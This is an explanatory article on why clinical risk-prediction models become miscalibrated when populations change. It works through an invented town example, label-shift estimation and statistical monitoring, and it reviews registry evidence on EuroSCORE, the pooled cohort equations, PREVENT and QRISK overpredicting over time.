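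The remaining disease might also be milder. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* simulates a disease as a continuous scale on which people above a cut-off count as ill. If the whole population moves down the scale, fewer people are above the cut-off. A larger share of the ill are only just above it, where a test easily misses them, and a larger share of the healthy are far below it. Sensitivity therefore falls and specificity rises. In the simulation, each varied by 30%.

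Finally, smoke might have caused a distinctive form of the disease. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses the term "manifestation shift" for a change in how a disease appears in the body. Suppose 800 of the original 2,000 ill children had the smoke-related form, and Model A detected 97.5% of those cases but only 85% of the others, giving an overall sensitivity of 90%. When the smoke-related cases disappear, its sensitivity falls to 85%, even though the model is the same and the disease looks the same in the remaining patients.

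The next table shows each of these possibilities for the 10,000 children after the closure, with prevalence at 12% in every case. The sensitivities and specificities are again invented.

| Effect of the closure, besides the lower prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Ill children missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 1,080 | 880 | 120 | 55% |
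| Healthy children cough less | 90% | 95% | 1,080 | 440 | 120 | 71% |
| The remaining disease is milder | 80% | 93% | 960 | 616 | 240 | 61% |
| A distinctive form disappears | 85% | 90% | 1,020 | 880 | 180 | 54% |

If healthy children cough much less, the positive predictive value is slightly higher than the 69% it was before the closure. With a milder disease, the main problem may be missed cases instead of false alarms. The prevalence correction is no longer exact in any of these situations, because the signs have become stronger or weaker evidence of disease. It is least accurate for a child who has signs found only in the smoke-related form. It might lower that child's estimated risk from 60% to 45%, even though nobody gets this form any more.

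Sensitivity and specificity often vary with prevalence in real tests. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) found a statistically significant effect on one or the other in 8 meta-analyses, 35% of those it examined. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. If the same holds when a disease becomes rarer in one town, specificity would tend to rise, and the fall from 69% to 55% would be somewhat overstated. But a meta-analysis compares studies of different groups of patients, which can differ in many ways besides prevalence, so it can't establish what would happen in one town over time.

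### Finding the cause before recalibrating

A clinic that notices overprediction can't tell from the overall observed-to-expected ratio whether it has Model A's problem or Model B's, because the ratio is below 1 in both. More detailed statistics can show which patients have the wrong risks, but may not show why. Butler and colleagues stress that a change in P(Y | X) can come from a changed causal mechanism, a hidden common cause or the way patients enter the records, and that each needs a different solution. In their hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and investigators try to fix it by giving more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. This doesn't help because the two hospitals' monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should have adjusted the measurements instead.

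Swaminathan and colleagues object to what they call reflexive recalibration, in which researchers adjust a model as soon as they find it miscalibrated, without asking why. They imagine a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. It works at Hospital A but is miscalibrated at Hospital B, where pathologists assess tumours differently. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's methods, the original model will be better there than a recalibrated one. They don't oppose recalibration in general, and they accept that finding the cause takes expertise and good data that a hospital may lack.

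Knowing the cause can also save time. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, an explanation of why a model is miscalibrated can apply to other places without anyone collecting more data. If a hospital knows that Model B depends on patients living near a working plant, it can stop relying on the model as soon as the plant closes, years before it has enough patient records to prove the error. But it will still need records from after the closure to measure how far the risk near the plant has fallen.

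## What can be known without outcome data

Model A's and Model B's errors were easy to count because the invented town included a list of which children were ill. Real clinics rarely have such a list, but they always have the model's inputs and outputs. Computer scientists call these unlabelled data because each record lacks the label (here, the outcome) that would show whether the prediction was right.

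### Why outcomes are missing or misleading

Some outcomes take a long time to arrive. A hospital has to wait a month to check a prediction of 30-day readmission, and a practice has to wait ten years to check a prediction of ten-year cardiovascular risk. By then, the results describe patients the model assessed a decade earlier.

Some outcomes are recorded only at another institution. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, checked a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center against the centre's own records, and acknowledge that they may have missed patients readmitted elsewhere. Missing outcomes like these can make a good model appear to overpredict. If a model predicts 100 readmissions and 100 occur, but 15 of them are at other hospitals, the observed-to-expected ratio will be 0.85 instead of 1.

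Successful treatment can have the same effect. If nurses call every high-risk patient and prevent some readmissions, the ratio falls below 1 because the model was useful. Davis and colleagues warn that a hospital that updates its model with such data may remove the signals that made it useful.

Clinics also tend to test mainly the patients whom the model flags, which causes verification bias. After the plant closes, Model A flags 1,960 children and misses 120 ill children among the other 8,040. Suppose every flagged child gets a definitive test, and one in ten of the others gets it for unrelated reasons.

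| | All children | Children who had the test |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and ill | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Flagged and healthy | 880 | 880 |
| Not flagged and ill | 120 | 12 |
| Not flagged and healthy | 7,920 | 792 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |
| Positive predictive value | 55% | 55% |

The clinic can calculate Model A's positive predictive value correctly from the tested children alone, because it depends only on flagged children and all of them were tested. A clinic that follows up every flag with a reliable test can therefore see false positives becoming more common among flagged patients, even if it knows nothing about the others. But from the tested children alone, the clinic would wrongly conclude that Model A misses almost nobody and flags half of all healthy children.

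### Predictions recorded as diagnoses

This check fails if nobody makes an independent diagnosis. A busy doctor might accept the model's flag and enter the disease in the child's record. If doctors did this for all 2,000 children whom Model B flags, its positive predictive value would appear to be 100%, even though only 200 of the children are ill. A model retrained on these records would then give every child near the old plant a risk of 100%.

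Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a feedback loop of this kind using records of 31,269 intensive-care patients and models that predict death. They were concerned that a doctor who trusts a mistaken prediction of death might give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient would then die. Whenever a model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the patient's outcome from survival to death with a probability that represented the doctor's trust in the model. The researchers then updated the model on the altered records and repeated the process with the next batch of patients.

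One of these models started with a false positive rate of 20%, so it wrongly predicted death for a fifth of the survivors. With further updates, this rate kept rising among test patients whose outcomes the simulation had not altered, while the AUC stayed about the same. After every update, the researchers reset the threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% on the training and update records, so a hospital with only those records would still have measured 20%.

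The false positive rate rose much less when the simulated doctors were sceptical of the model. It also rose more slowly when the researchers retrained the model on all the records, including the original ones, than when they used only the newest batch. But after a plant closure the original records are outdated, so the clinic needs recent ones, which the model may have influenced.

Adam and colleagues altered the outcomes by a fixed rule and didn't observe any doctors, so their results don't show how often such loops occur. Death after losing treatment also differs from a recorded diagnosis, which can be wrong. A child with a mistaken diagnosis may be perfectly healthy, and a later test could correct the record.

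### Estimating prevalence from the alert rate

A clinic without trustworthy outcomes can still count its flags. The alert rate is the share of all patients whom the model flags, and it includes both ill and healthy people:

alert rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

The false positive rate is one minus the specificity. Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (alert rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

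Model A has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. After the closure, its alert rate is 19.6%, so the estimated prevalence is (0.196 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 12%, which matches the true prevalence. The clinic can use this estimate in the prevalence correction without testing any children.

The estimate is less precise than one from definitive tests on the same number of children. If the clinic knows the sensitivity and false positive rate exactly, it can estimate the prevalence within 3 percentage points from the model's flag results for about 1,050 children, which are already in its computer. Definitive tests would give the same precision with about 450 children.

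The same calculation works for any number of diseases, and epidemiologists published an early version of it in 1966. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) applied it to modern machine-learning models and analysed how large its errors can be. Its example is a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease and the model flags about 0.1% of them. In January, the same model flags 5%, so the patients must have changed. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true prevalence is even higher than 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare should underestimate it in uncertain cases. If the model detects half of all cases, for example, the calculation gives a prevalence of 9.9%.

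The method rests on three assumptions:

- The change is a prevalence shift.
- The training data included examples of every disease that patients now have.
- The model's outputs differ enough between diseases to tell them apart. With one disease, this just means that the sensitivity and the false positive rate are not equal.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the frequencies of the model's outputs change if and only if the prevalence changes. Developers can check the last two assumptions on the old data, but not the first.

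*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) proposed a method that uses each patient's predicted risk instead of the number of flags. It is a version of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a general procedure for estimating unknown quantities by repeated approximation. The clinic averages the predicted risks of its current patients to get a first estimate of the new prevalence. It then corrects every risk for that prevalence by Bayes' rule, averages the corrected risks to get a better estimate, and repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. For Model A, starting from the old prevalence of 20%, the estimates are 15.7%, 13.9%, 13.0% and 12.6%, and they eventually reach 12%.

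Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of cases from two classes, then applied it to test sets in which the true share of the first class ranged from 10% to 90%.

| True share | EM estimate | Estimate from the alert-rate method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

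Both methods gave estimates that were too close to the 50% in the training data. For the alert-rate method, a likely reason is that the researchers measured the network's error rates on its own training cases, where models usually perform better than on new cases. Small mistakes in these rates matter a lot when a disease is rare. If Model A really flagged 12% of healthy children instead of 10%, the clinic would estimate the prevalence at 14% instead of 12%.

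Even rough estimates of the share improved the network's decisions. When the true share was 10%, the network classified 90.1% of cases correctly without correction, 93.6% when corrected with the EM estimate, and 94.0% when corrected with the true share.

### When the closure changes more than the prevalence

The formula is much less reliable if the closure also changes how ill or healthy children look. The previous section gave three ways in which this could happen to Model A, each with a true prevalence of 12%. A clinic that didn't know about these changes would still use the old sensitivity and false positive rate, with these results:

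| Effect of the closure, besides the lower prevalence | Alert rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 12.0% |
| Healthy children cough less | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| The remaining disease is milder | 15.8% | 7.2% |
| A distinctive form disappears | 19.0% | 11.3% |

If healthy children cough less, the estimate is about half the true prevalence, and the correction makes the model worse. The correction lowers a flagged child's estimated risk from 69% to 38%, but the true risk is now 71% because the model flags fewer healthy children. A clinic that refers children with a risk of at least 50% would stop referring any flagged children. The clinic wrongly calculated that the model overdiagnosed after the closure, and correcting for this would cause missed diagnoses.

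Sometimes the estimated prevalence is impossible, which shows that something is wrong. For example, an alert rate of 8% would give Model A's town a negative prevalence. But an error can go unnoticed when the estimate is plausible, such as 6.5%.

### The error that unlabelled data cannot reveal

Model B, which uses only the home address, had a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 14.3% while the plant was running. After the closure it flags the same 2,000 of 10,000 children, so its alert rate is still 20%. The formula gives

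(0.2 − 0.143) / (0.5 − 0.143) = 0.16

This is the old prevalence, while the true one is 10%. The EM method does no better, because Model B's predicted risks still average 16% and the estimate therefore stays at its starting value.

Two towns could have the same addresses, with a working plant in one and a plant that closed some years ago in the other. Model B's inputs and outputs would be identical in both. Any method that uses only these must return the same answer for both towns, so it has to be wrong about at least one of them. Using a more sophisticated algorithm, or applying it to more children's inputs and outputs, wouldn't change this.

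In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available data and assumptions allow only one value for it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about when a model's accuracy on new data is identifiable. Suppose we know the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes for the old patients, P(X, Y), and the distribution of inputs for the new patients, P(X). With no restrictions on the kind of model, its accuracy on the new patients is identifiable if and only if these distributions, together with any assumptions about the shift, determine a single P(Y | X) for the new patients. Finding the model's current accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model for the new patients.

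The same problem can arise when the alert rate does change. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the new inputs are equally consistent with prevalence shift and covariate shift, but the model's error differs between the two. Model A's drop to 1,960 flags is similarly ambiguous. The disease could have become rarer, or the mix of children could have changed so that fewer have signs of disease, while the risk for a child with given signs stayed the same.

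| | If it is prevalence shift | If it is covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Children flagged | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| Ill children | 1,200 | 1,574 |
| False alarms | 880 | 603 |
| Positive predictive value | 55% | 69% |

In the second case, Model A's predictions are still right and the clinic should leave them alone.

Unlabelled data can still be useful. Garg and colleagues later developed a way to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence in its predictions, and its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods on a range of image and text datasets. They say the method must fail for some kinds of shift, and Model B is such a case. If we treat its flags as decisions, Model B was right about 80% of the children before the closure and 74% afterwards. Its confidence in each prediction stayed the same, so the estimate would not change.

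The result also doesn't rule out using other information, such as the news that a plant has closed. Dockès and colleagues point out that knowing what caused a shift helps researchers work out which parts of the data it left unchanged. Other medical records can help too. Suppose the clinic also has a symptom-based test with the same sensitivity and specificity as Model A. Among children near the plant, where the disease rate fell from 40% to 10%, the share with a positive test would fall from 42% to 18%, the same as in the rest of the town. The clinic could detect the lower disease rate this way without any confirmed diagnoses, but only if the closure hasn't changed the test's sensitivity or specificity.

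If a clinic's alert rate changes by more than chance can explain, the patients or the way the clinic records them must have changed. But the model may become badly wrong without any change in the alert rate.

### How many outcomes are enough

A clinic can find Model B's error with few outcomes if it chooses the patients at random. Suppose it gives a definitive test to a random sample of 125 children, of whom, on average, 25 live near the plant and are flagged. If the model is still right, 40% of those 25 should be ill. If the plant's closure has lowered the rate to that of the rest of the town, 10% should be ill. The clinic could decide in advance to treat the model as outdated if 5 or fewer of the 25 are ill.

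| | Model still right (40% ill) | Model outdated (10% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of ill children among 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Chance that 5 or fewer are ill | 3% | 97% |

Twenty-five tests are enough because the error is large. Model A's positive predictive value falls only from 69% to 55%, and a clinic would need to test about 160 flagged children to detect that drop as reliably.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want clinics to make this kind of test routine. They argue that hospitals now check their models by hand, at irregular intervals, and often only after something has gone wrong. Under their proposal, a clinic would choose a measure of performance *M* and the largest drop it is prepared to accept, *τ*, and then test two hypotheses:

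- H₀: *M* before − *M* now ≤ *τ*
- H₁: *M* before − *M* now > *τ*

The clinic also decides how often it will tolerate a false alarm. If it accepts a drop of 10 percentage points in Model B's positive predictive value, from 40% to 30%, it should raise the alarm only if 3 or fewer of the 25 flagged children are ill. The chance of a false alarm is then at most about 3%, but the chance of detecting the actual fall to 10% is 76% instead of 97%. If 76% is too low, the clinic can test more children. Accepting some drop is useful because, as Davis and colleagues note, a difference can be statistically significant and still make no practical difference to patients.

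Dolin and colleagues propose separate tests for changes in the data. Some need no outcomes, but the test for concept shift does. A clinic that saved money by collecting outcomes only after the inputs had changed would never test Model B for concept shift.

Finding out why a model has gone wrong takes more outcome data than noticing that it has. Dolin and colleagues suggest comparing inputs before and after the change, separately for ill and healthy people, because a pure prevalence shift leaves the inputs in both groups unchanged. In Model B's town, half of the ill children lived near the plant while it was running, and a fifth did afterwards. About 30 ill children are enough to tell these shares apart reliably. At a prevalence of 10%, the clinic would have to test about 300 randomly chosen children to find that many. To estimate the new risk in each area to within 5 percentage points, it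 would need to test about 140 children from near the plant and 140 from elsewhere.

The unflagged children in the sample also matter, because they are the only source of information about missed cases. But only 1.5% of the children whom Model A doesn't flag after the closure are ill, so a sample of 100 unflagged children would contain one or two ill children on average and would have a 22% chance of containing none.

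A clinic can still save effort by testing flagged and unflagged children at different rates, provided it chooses at random within each group and records the rates. If it tests every flagged child and a random tenth of the others, it counts each tested child in the second group ten times. In the earlier example, the 12 missed cases then count as 120, and the estimated sensitivity falls from 99% to the correct 90%. This calculation no longer works if doctors choose whom to test, because they will probably pick the children who look most ill.

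Cheaper substitutes for a definitive test include billing codes and laboratory results, but Dolin and colleagues caution that these are noisy and can become less reliable over time. A substitute that depends on whether the model flagged the patient would bring back the feedback loop. Ideally, the doctors who test the children should not know which ones Model B has flagged.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a clinic tests 25 new flagged children every month and accepts a 3% chance of a false alarm each time, it has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical procedures that control false alarms across many tests, though stricter limits require more outcomes or slow detection. Small hospitals may not have enough patients for this, and Davis and colleagues suggest they could monitor their models jointly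 by pooling data through health information exchanges, the networks that let hospitals share patient records.

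## Long-running registries: risk scores that came to predict too much

Hospitals in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands report their heart operations to national registries, along with whether each patient died, so researchers can compare a risk score's predictions with the actual deaths year after year. Health-care organisations and general practices keep similar records of heart attacks and strokes.

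The scores in these studies are regression formulas with a short list of inputs, not modern machine learning models, and they predict a future event instead of diagnosing a disease the patient already has. They are still useful evidence because developers fit them, like machine learning models, to the records of past patients, and a published formula stays the same for years. If its errors grow, the cause must be a change in the patients, their care or the way hospitals record them. The registry data don't show whether a model with hundreds of inputs would become outdated faster or more slowly.

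### EuroSCORE and safer heart surgery

The European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation, or EuroSCORE, estimates a patient's chance of dying after heart surgery. Its developers collected their data in eight European countries between September and December 1995, according to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, and published the score in 1999. One version adds up points for each risk factor. The other is a logistic regression, like the invented Model B, with an intercept and a weight for each risk factor, such as age or poor kidney function. The developers fitted these numbers to the 1995 patients, so if operations later become safer for everyone, the intercept and every prediction will be too high.

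Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, tracked the performance of the logistic EuroSCORE across 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37, so by the end the formula predicted almost three deaths for each one that occurred. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

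Predicted risk rose because the average age of patients increased from 64.6 to 67.2 over the period and a smaller share of the operations were simple coronary bypasses. A prognostic model should handle this kind of change, because it gives older patients a higher risk. But it could not account for better surgery and aftercare. The ratio of observed to predicted mortality halved over the decade, which means that a patient at the end had roughly half the risk of dying of a patient with the same recorded characteristics at the start. This is concept shift, and here it lowered most patients' risks together, so the formula could still rank them well. Some of the apparent change might also come from hospitals recording risk factors more thoroughly, which would make the same patient look sicker on paper.

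The trend continued after 2011. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers the whole UK from 2002 to 2016. Among patients in their seventies, the average predicted risk of death rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while the actual death rate fell from 5.1% to 3.0%, so the ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell from 0.65 to 0.28. Among those aged 80 and over, the death rate fell from 8.9% to 4.4%, and the ratio from 0.63 to 0.29.

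Overprediction of this size can hide poor care, because hospitals also used EuroSCORE as a benchmark. In 2011, a hospital with typical patients and a death rate of 5.6%, twice the average, would have appeared to be doing better than expected because the formula predicted 7.6%.

Overprediction can also lead to too little treatment. *The European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation (EuroSCORE) is not appropriate for withholding surgery* studied patients who had surgery for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Among the 237 patients with a predicted risk above 20%, the average predicted risk of death was 38.7%, but only 11.4% died. A surgeon who trusted the score might have refused to operate on many of them. Overprediction can cause either overtreatment or undertreatment, depending on whether doctors take a high risk as a reason to treat or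 a reason not to.

### The replacement for EuroSCORE

*EuroSCORE II* (Nashef, Roques and colleagues, 2012) replaced the old formula using data on 22,381 patients who had surgery at 154 hospitals in 43 countries during 12 weeks of 2010. The old logistic formula predicted that 7.57% of these patients would die, but only 3.9% did. The researchers refitted the weights and revised some inputs. For example, the old score used an outdated definition of unstable angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart), based on whether the patient was receiving nitrates through a drip.

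EuroSCORE II predicted a death rate of 3.95% for 5,553 patients whom the researchers had held back for testing, and the actual rate was 4.18%. But these patients were a random quarter of the full dataset, which covered 12 weeks, so the test couldn't show how long the predictions would stay accurate.

*Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) tested EuroSCORE II on 103,404 operations performed in the Netherlands between 2013 and 2019. The score's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.89, but it consistently overestimated deaths. Across three-month periods, the ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95.

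This range doesn't show a steady decline like the British one, and the formula's age may not be the only reason the Dutch ratios were low. Dutch hospitals could have been safer than the average of the 154 development hospitals from the start. Results elsewhere suggest that location matters a great deal. *Validation of EuroSCORE II in atrial fibrillation heart surgery patients* found a nearly perfect ratio of 1.03 in a Polish registry. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports that the formula predicted far too few deaths at a Latin American hospital 2,600 metres above sea level, where 7.9% of 1,486 patients died against a predicted 3.1%, a ratio of 2.50. The British series is better evidence that the formula aged because it follows one country's hospitals over ten years.

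In all of these cases, the outcome data were good enough to expose the error, but someone still had to collect new data and persuade hospitals to switch models. Hospitals know within weeks whether a surgical patient has died, and in the British data the formula was predicting too many deaths by 2001, two years after its publication. The EuroSCORE group acknowledges in its history of the project that the original model was out of date within a few years, yet the replacement didn't appear until 2012. Twelve years after collecting the data for EuroSCORE II, the group announced that this model needed recalibration too. In July 2026, EuroSCORE II was still the current calculator on the EuroSCORE website, with a third version in development.

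### The pooled cohort equations

American doctors have used a different set of formulas to decide who should take statins. In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association adopted the pooled cohort equations, which estimate a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Their guidelines recommended a statin at a risk of 7.5% or more.

Duff-Brown (2018) reports in *Millions could have incorrect statin, aspirin and blood pressure prescriptions* that one of the main datasets behind the equations came from people who were 30 to 62 in 1948. Diets, environments and medical treatment had all changed since then, and the researcher Sanjay Basu compared using the equations to relying on "our grandparents' data".

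In *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations*, Yadlowsky, Basu and colleagues (2018) refitted the equations with more recent data on 26,689 adults from six American cohorts (groups of people whom researchers follow over time). They found that the 2013 version overestimated risk by an average of 20%. Their revision would move about 11.8 million American adults from above the 7.5% threshold to below it.

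An average error of 20% can affect so many people because a small difference in risk can change the treatment decision for anyone near the threshold. If every prediction were exactly 20% too high, we would correct each one by dividing it by 1.2. Someone with a predicted risk of 30% would now have a risk of 25% and would still qualify for a statin. But everyone with a predicted risk between 7.5% and 9% would drop below the 7.5% threshold, and many more people have risks in that range than have very high ones.

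The actual errors were less uniform. They were especially large among Black adults, a third of whom had extreme estimates compared with white adults with the same risk factors. According to Duff-Brown, the old equations may have underestimated many African Americans' risk, partly because the original data included too few of them. Old data therefore explain only some of the errors. Lowering every estimate to account for the lower rate of heart attacks would have made these underestimates worse.

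In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced new equations called PREVENT. Their developers used more recent and more diverse data, removed race as an input and added kidney function. *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates* (Anderson, Wilson and Sussman, 2024) applied both sets of equations to a national survey sample of 3,785 adults aged 40 to 75 who had no known cardiovascular disease. The average ten-year risk was 8.0% with the pooled cohort equations and 4.3% with PREVENT. If doctors kept the existing thresholds, the number of Americans who qualified for a statin would fall from 45.4 million to 28.3 million. Of those who would no longer qualify, 4.1 million were already taking one.

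PREVENT thus lowered the average risk by almost half, much more than correcting a 20% overestimate would require. Anderson and colleagues compared two sets of predictions and had no records of later heart attacks, so they could measure how far the equations disagree but not tell which one is right.

### Does treatment explain the overprediction?

Defenders of the old equations can point out that a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without it. Successful treatment can make accurate predictions look too high, as it did when nurses' calls prevented readmissions. If statins reduce heart attacks and strokes among 1,000 people from 100 to 70, a formula refitted to these results will put similar people's risk at 7% instead of 10%, and some of them may not be prescribed the statins that lowered it.

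Statin use differs from the closure of a polluting plant because the old risk could return if people stopped taking the drugs. Once the plant has closed, nobody needs to know how many children would have become ill if it had stayed open. EuroSCORE is closer to the plant, because a patient considering surgery wants to know the risk with today's surgeons.

*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with the records of 193,885 members of a Californian health system. PCE stands for the pooled cohort equations, and ASCVD for atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, which here means heart attacks, strokes and deaths from coronary heart disease. The members were all between 40 and 75 in 2013, had no diabetes or known cardiovascular disease, and had not received a statin in the previous two years.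 Over the next ten years, 48.8% filled at least one statin prescription. The pattern is clearest among people whose predicted risk was between 7.5% and 10%.

| | PCE: predicted | PCE: observed | Ratio | PREVENT: predicted | PREVENT: observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the band | 8.7% | 4.5% | 0.52 | 8.6% | 8.1% | 0.94 |
| Never took a statin | 8.6% | 8.3% | 0.97 | 8.6% | 13.5% | 1.57 |
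| Took a statin at some point | 8.7% | 3.0% | 0.34 | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.71 |

In the whole group, the pooled cohort equations predicted almost twice as many events as occurred, while PREVENT was nearly right. Among people who never took a statin, PREVENT predicted far too few events and the pooled cohort equations were nearly right. Lee and colleagues conclude that the pooled cohort equations come closer to a patient's risk without statins, and that doctors who rely on PREVENT alone may leave high-risk people untreated. But among people who never took a statin and had a predicted risk of 10% or more, the pooled cohort equations were still too high, predicting 17.0% when the observed rate was 13.3%.

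The comparison has a serious weakness, because patients and doctors chose who took a statin. In the band covered by the old equations, 3.0% of statin users had an event, compared with 8.3% of the others. That is almost two-thirds lower, a bigger difference than statins produce. *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* (Pate, van Staa and Emsley, 2020) estimated from English records that starting a statin lowers the rate of cardiovascular events by about 20% to 30%, in reasonable agreement with trials. The two Californian groups must therefore have differed in other ways.

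One likely difference comes from how Lee and colleagues defined the groups. Patients counted as statin users if they filled a prescription at any time before an event or the end of the study. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year, before a doctor had suggested a statin, went into the group that never took one. Someone who started a statin in the sixth year had, by definition, gone five years without a heart attack. This sorting raises the event rate in the untreated group and lowers it in the treated group, even if the drug has no effect.

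A rough calculation avoids the problem by keeping statin users and non-users in one group. About 15,800 people had a risk between 7.5% and 10% according to the old equations, and 710 of them had an event, including 341 who had taken a statin. If statins lowered the users' risk by 30%, the users would have had about 487 events without them. Adding the 369 events among people who never took a statin gives 856, or 5.4% of the whole group, compared with the 8.7% that the old equations predicted. On this estimate, statins explain only about a fifth of the gap between the predicted and observed rates.

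The same calculation for PREVENT gives an untreated risk of about 10.0%, compared with a prediction of 8.6%. PREVENT seems to underestimate the risk without statins, as Lee and colleagues argue, but by much less than their comparison suggests. The underestimate is also smaller than the old equations' overestimate. The calculation leaves out other treatments, such as drugs for high blood pressure, which may have prevented events too. It also assumes that statin users benefited for the whole ten years, although only 11.3% of them had a supply for more than 80% of the time. Allowing for this would make the share that statins explain smaller.

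### The falling rate in England

Pate and colleagues studied the same problem in England with the records of 3,855,660 patients from 1998 to 2015. General practitioners there use QRISK3, whose developers refit the QRISK models to a moving window of recent data. But a model fitted to a long window reflects the average rate across all those years, so it can be out of date as soon as its developers finish it. If the rate falls by 5% a year and each of 18 years contributes the same number of patients, the average will be about 60% higher than the rate in the final year.

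The researchers built a model with the same inputs as QRISK3, using patients who entered the records before 2010, and tested it on those who entered later. It predicted far too many cardiovascular events over five years. They then added the date on which each patient entered:

rate of events = baseline rate × e^(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *cT*)

Each *x* is a patient characteristic, each *b* is its weight, *T* is the entry date, and *c* describes the trend. If *c* is negative, a patient who enters later has a lower risk than an earlier patient with the same age, blood pressure and other characteristics. The extra term removed most of the overprediction.

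Pate and colleagues were worried that statins might be causing the decline. If they were, a model that included the trend would lower people's predicted risks, and doctors would stop prescribing the drug that had made the risks fall. So the researchers also fitted a marginal structural model, a method for estimating the effect of a treatment that patients start at different times. It weights the patients so that, in the weighted data, starting a statin no longer depends on how a patient's health has changed since entry. The model can then estimate what each person's risk would be if nobody started a statin.

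| Average predicted five-year risk of later patients | Without the trend | With the trend | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, standard model | 1.28% | 0.83% | 36% |
| Men, standard model | 1.91% | 1.27% | 33% |
| Women, if nobody started a statin | 1.29% | 0.86% | 33% |
| Men, if nobody started a statin | 1.94% | 1.31% | 33% |

The reduction was almost as large when the model allowed for statins, so they can't have been the main cause. Too few patients took them to explain most of it, since only 1% to 2% started a statin each year. Even if 10% had taken one for the full five years and lowered their risk by 30%, the average risk would have fallen by just 3%.

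The cause of the decline remains unknown. Pate and colleagues suggest that other drugs, healthier living or changes in how doctors record disease could be responsible, although a change in recording is less likely because many of the events came from hospital and death records. The method assumes that the researchers measured everything that affected both statin use and cardiovascular disease, but more than half the patients had no cholesterol measurement. Pate and colleagues wanted others to reproduce the result before doctors changed their practice.

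*Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* offers some support. It introduced QR4, a successor to QRISK3, and found that QRISK3 overpredicted risk among people in England with higher predicted risks. But if a formula assumes that heart disease falls every year and the real decline slows, it will eventually predict too few events.

### Why a corrected model need not mean less treatment

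The number of people who get treatment depends on the threshold as well as the formula. The March 2026 revision of the American guideline replaced the equations and lowered the thresholds. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, by Khan and Eaton, summarizes the new rules for people without known cardiovascular disease.

| | Earlier guideline, with the pooled cohort equations | 2026 guideline, with PREVENT |
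|---|---|---|
| Statin recommended | Ten-year risk of 7.5% or more | Ten-year risk of 5% or more |
| Statin an option after discussion | Ten-year risk of 5% to 7.5% | Ten-year risk of 3% to 5% |
| Statin an option despite a low ten-year risk | No rule based on 30-year risk | Ages 30 to 59, if the 30-year risk is 10% or more or LDL cholesterol is 160 to 189 mg/dL |

Much of the change in the ten-year thresholds is just a change of scale. In the survey that Anderson and colleagues used, the average PREVENT risk was 54% of the average risk from the old equations. If every prediction shrank to 54% of its old value, the old threshold of 7.5% would become about 4%, and the old 5% would become about 2.7%. The new thresholds of 5% and 3% are slightly higher than these, so on their own they should reduce treatment a little. The two sets of equations also rank people about equally well, with AUCs of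 0.723 for PREVENT and 0.725 for the old equations in the Californian study.

Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, used survey data on 24,199 adults aged 30 to 79 to separate the effect of switching to PREVENT from the effect of lowering the threshold. Switching to PREVENT at the old threshold of 7.5% would remove 10.4 million people from the group who take a statin or have a firm recommendation to take one. Lowering the threshold to 5% would add back 7.4 million, for a net reduction of 3.0 million.

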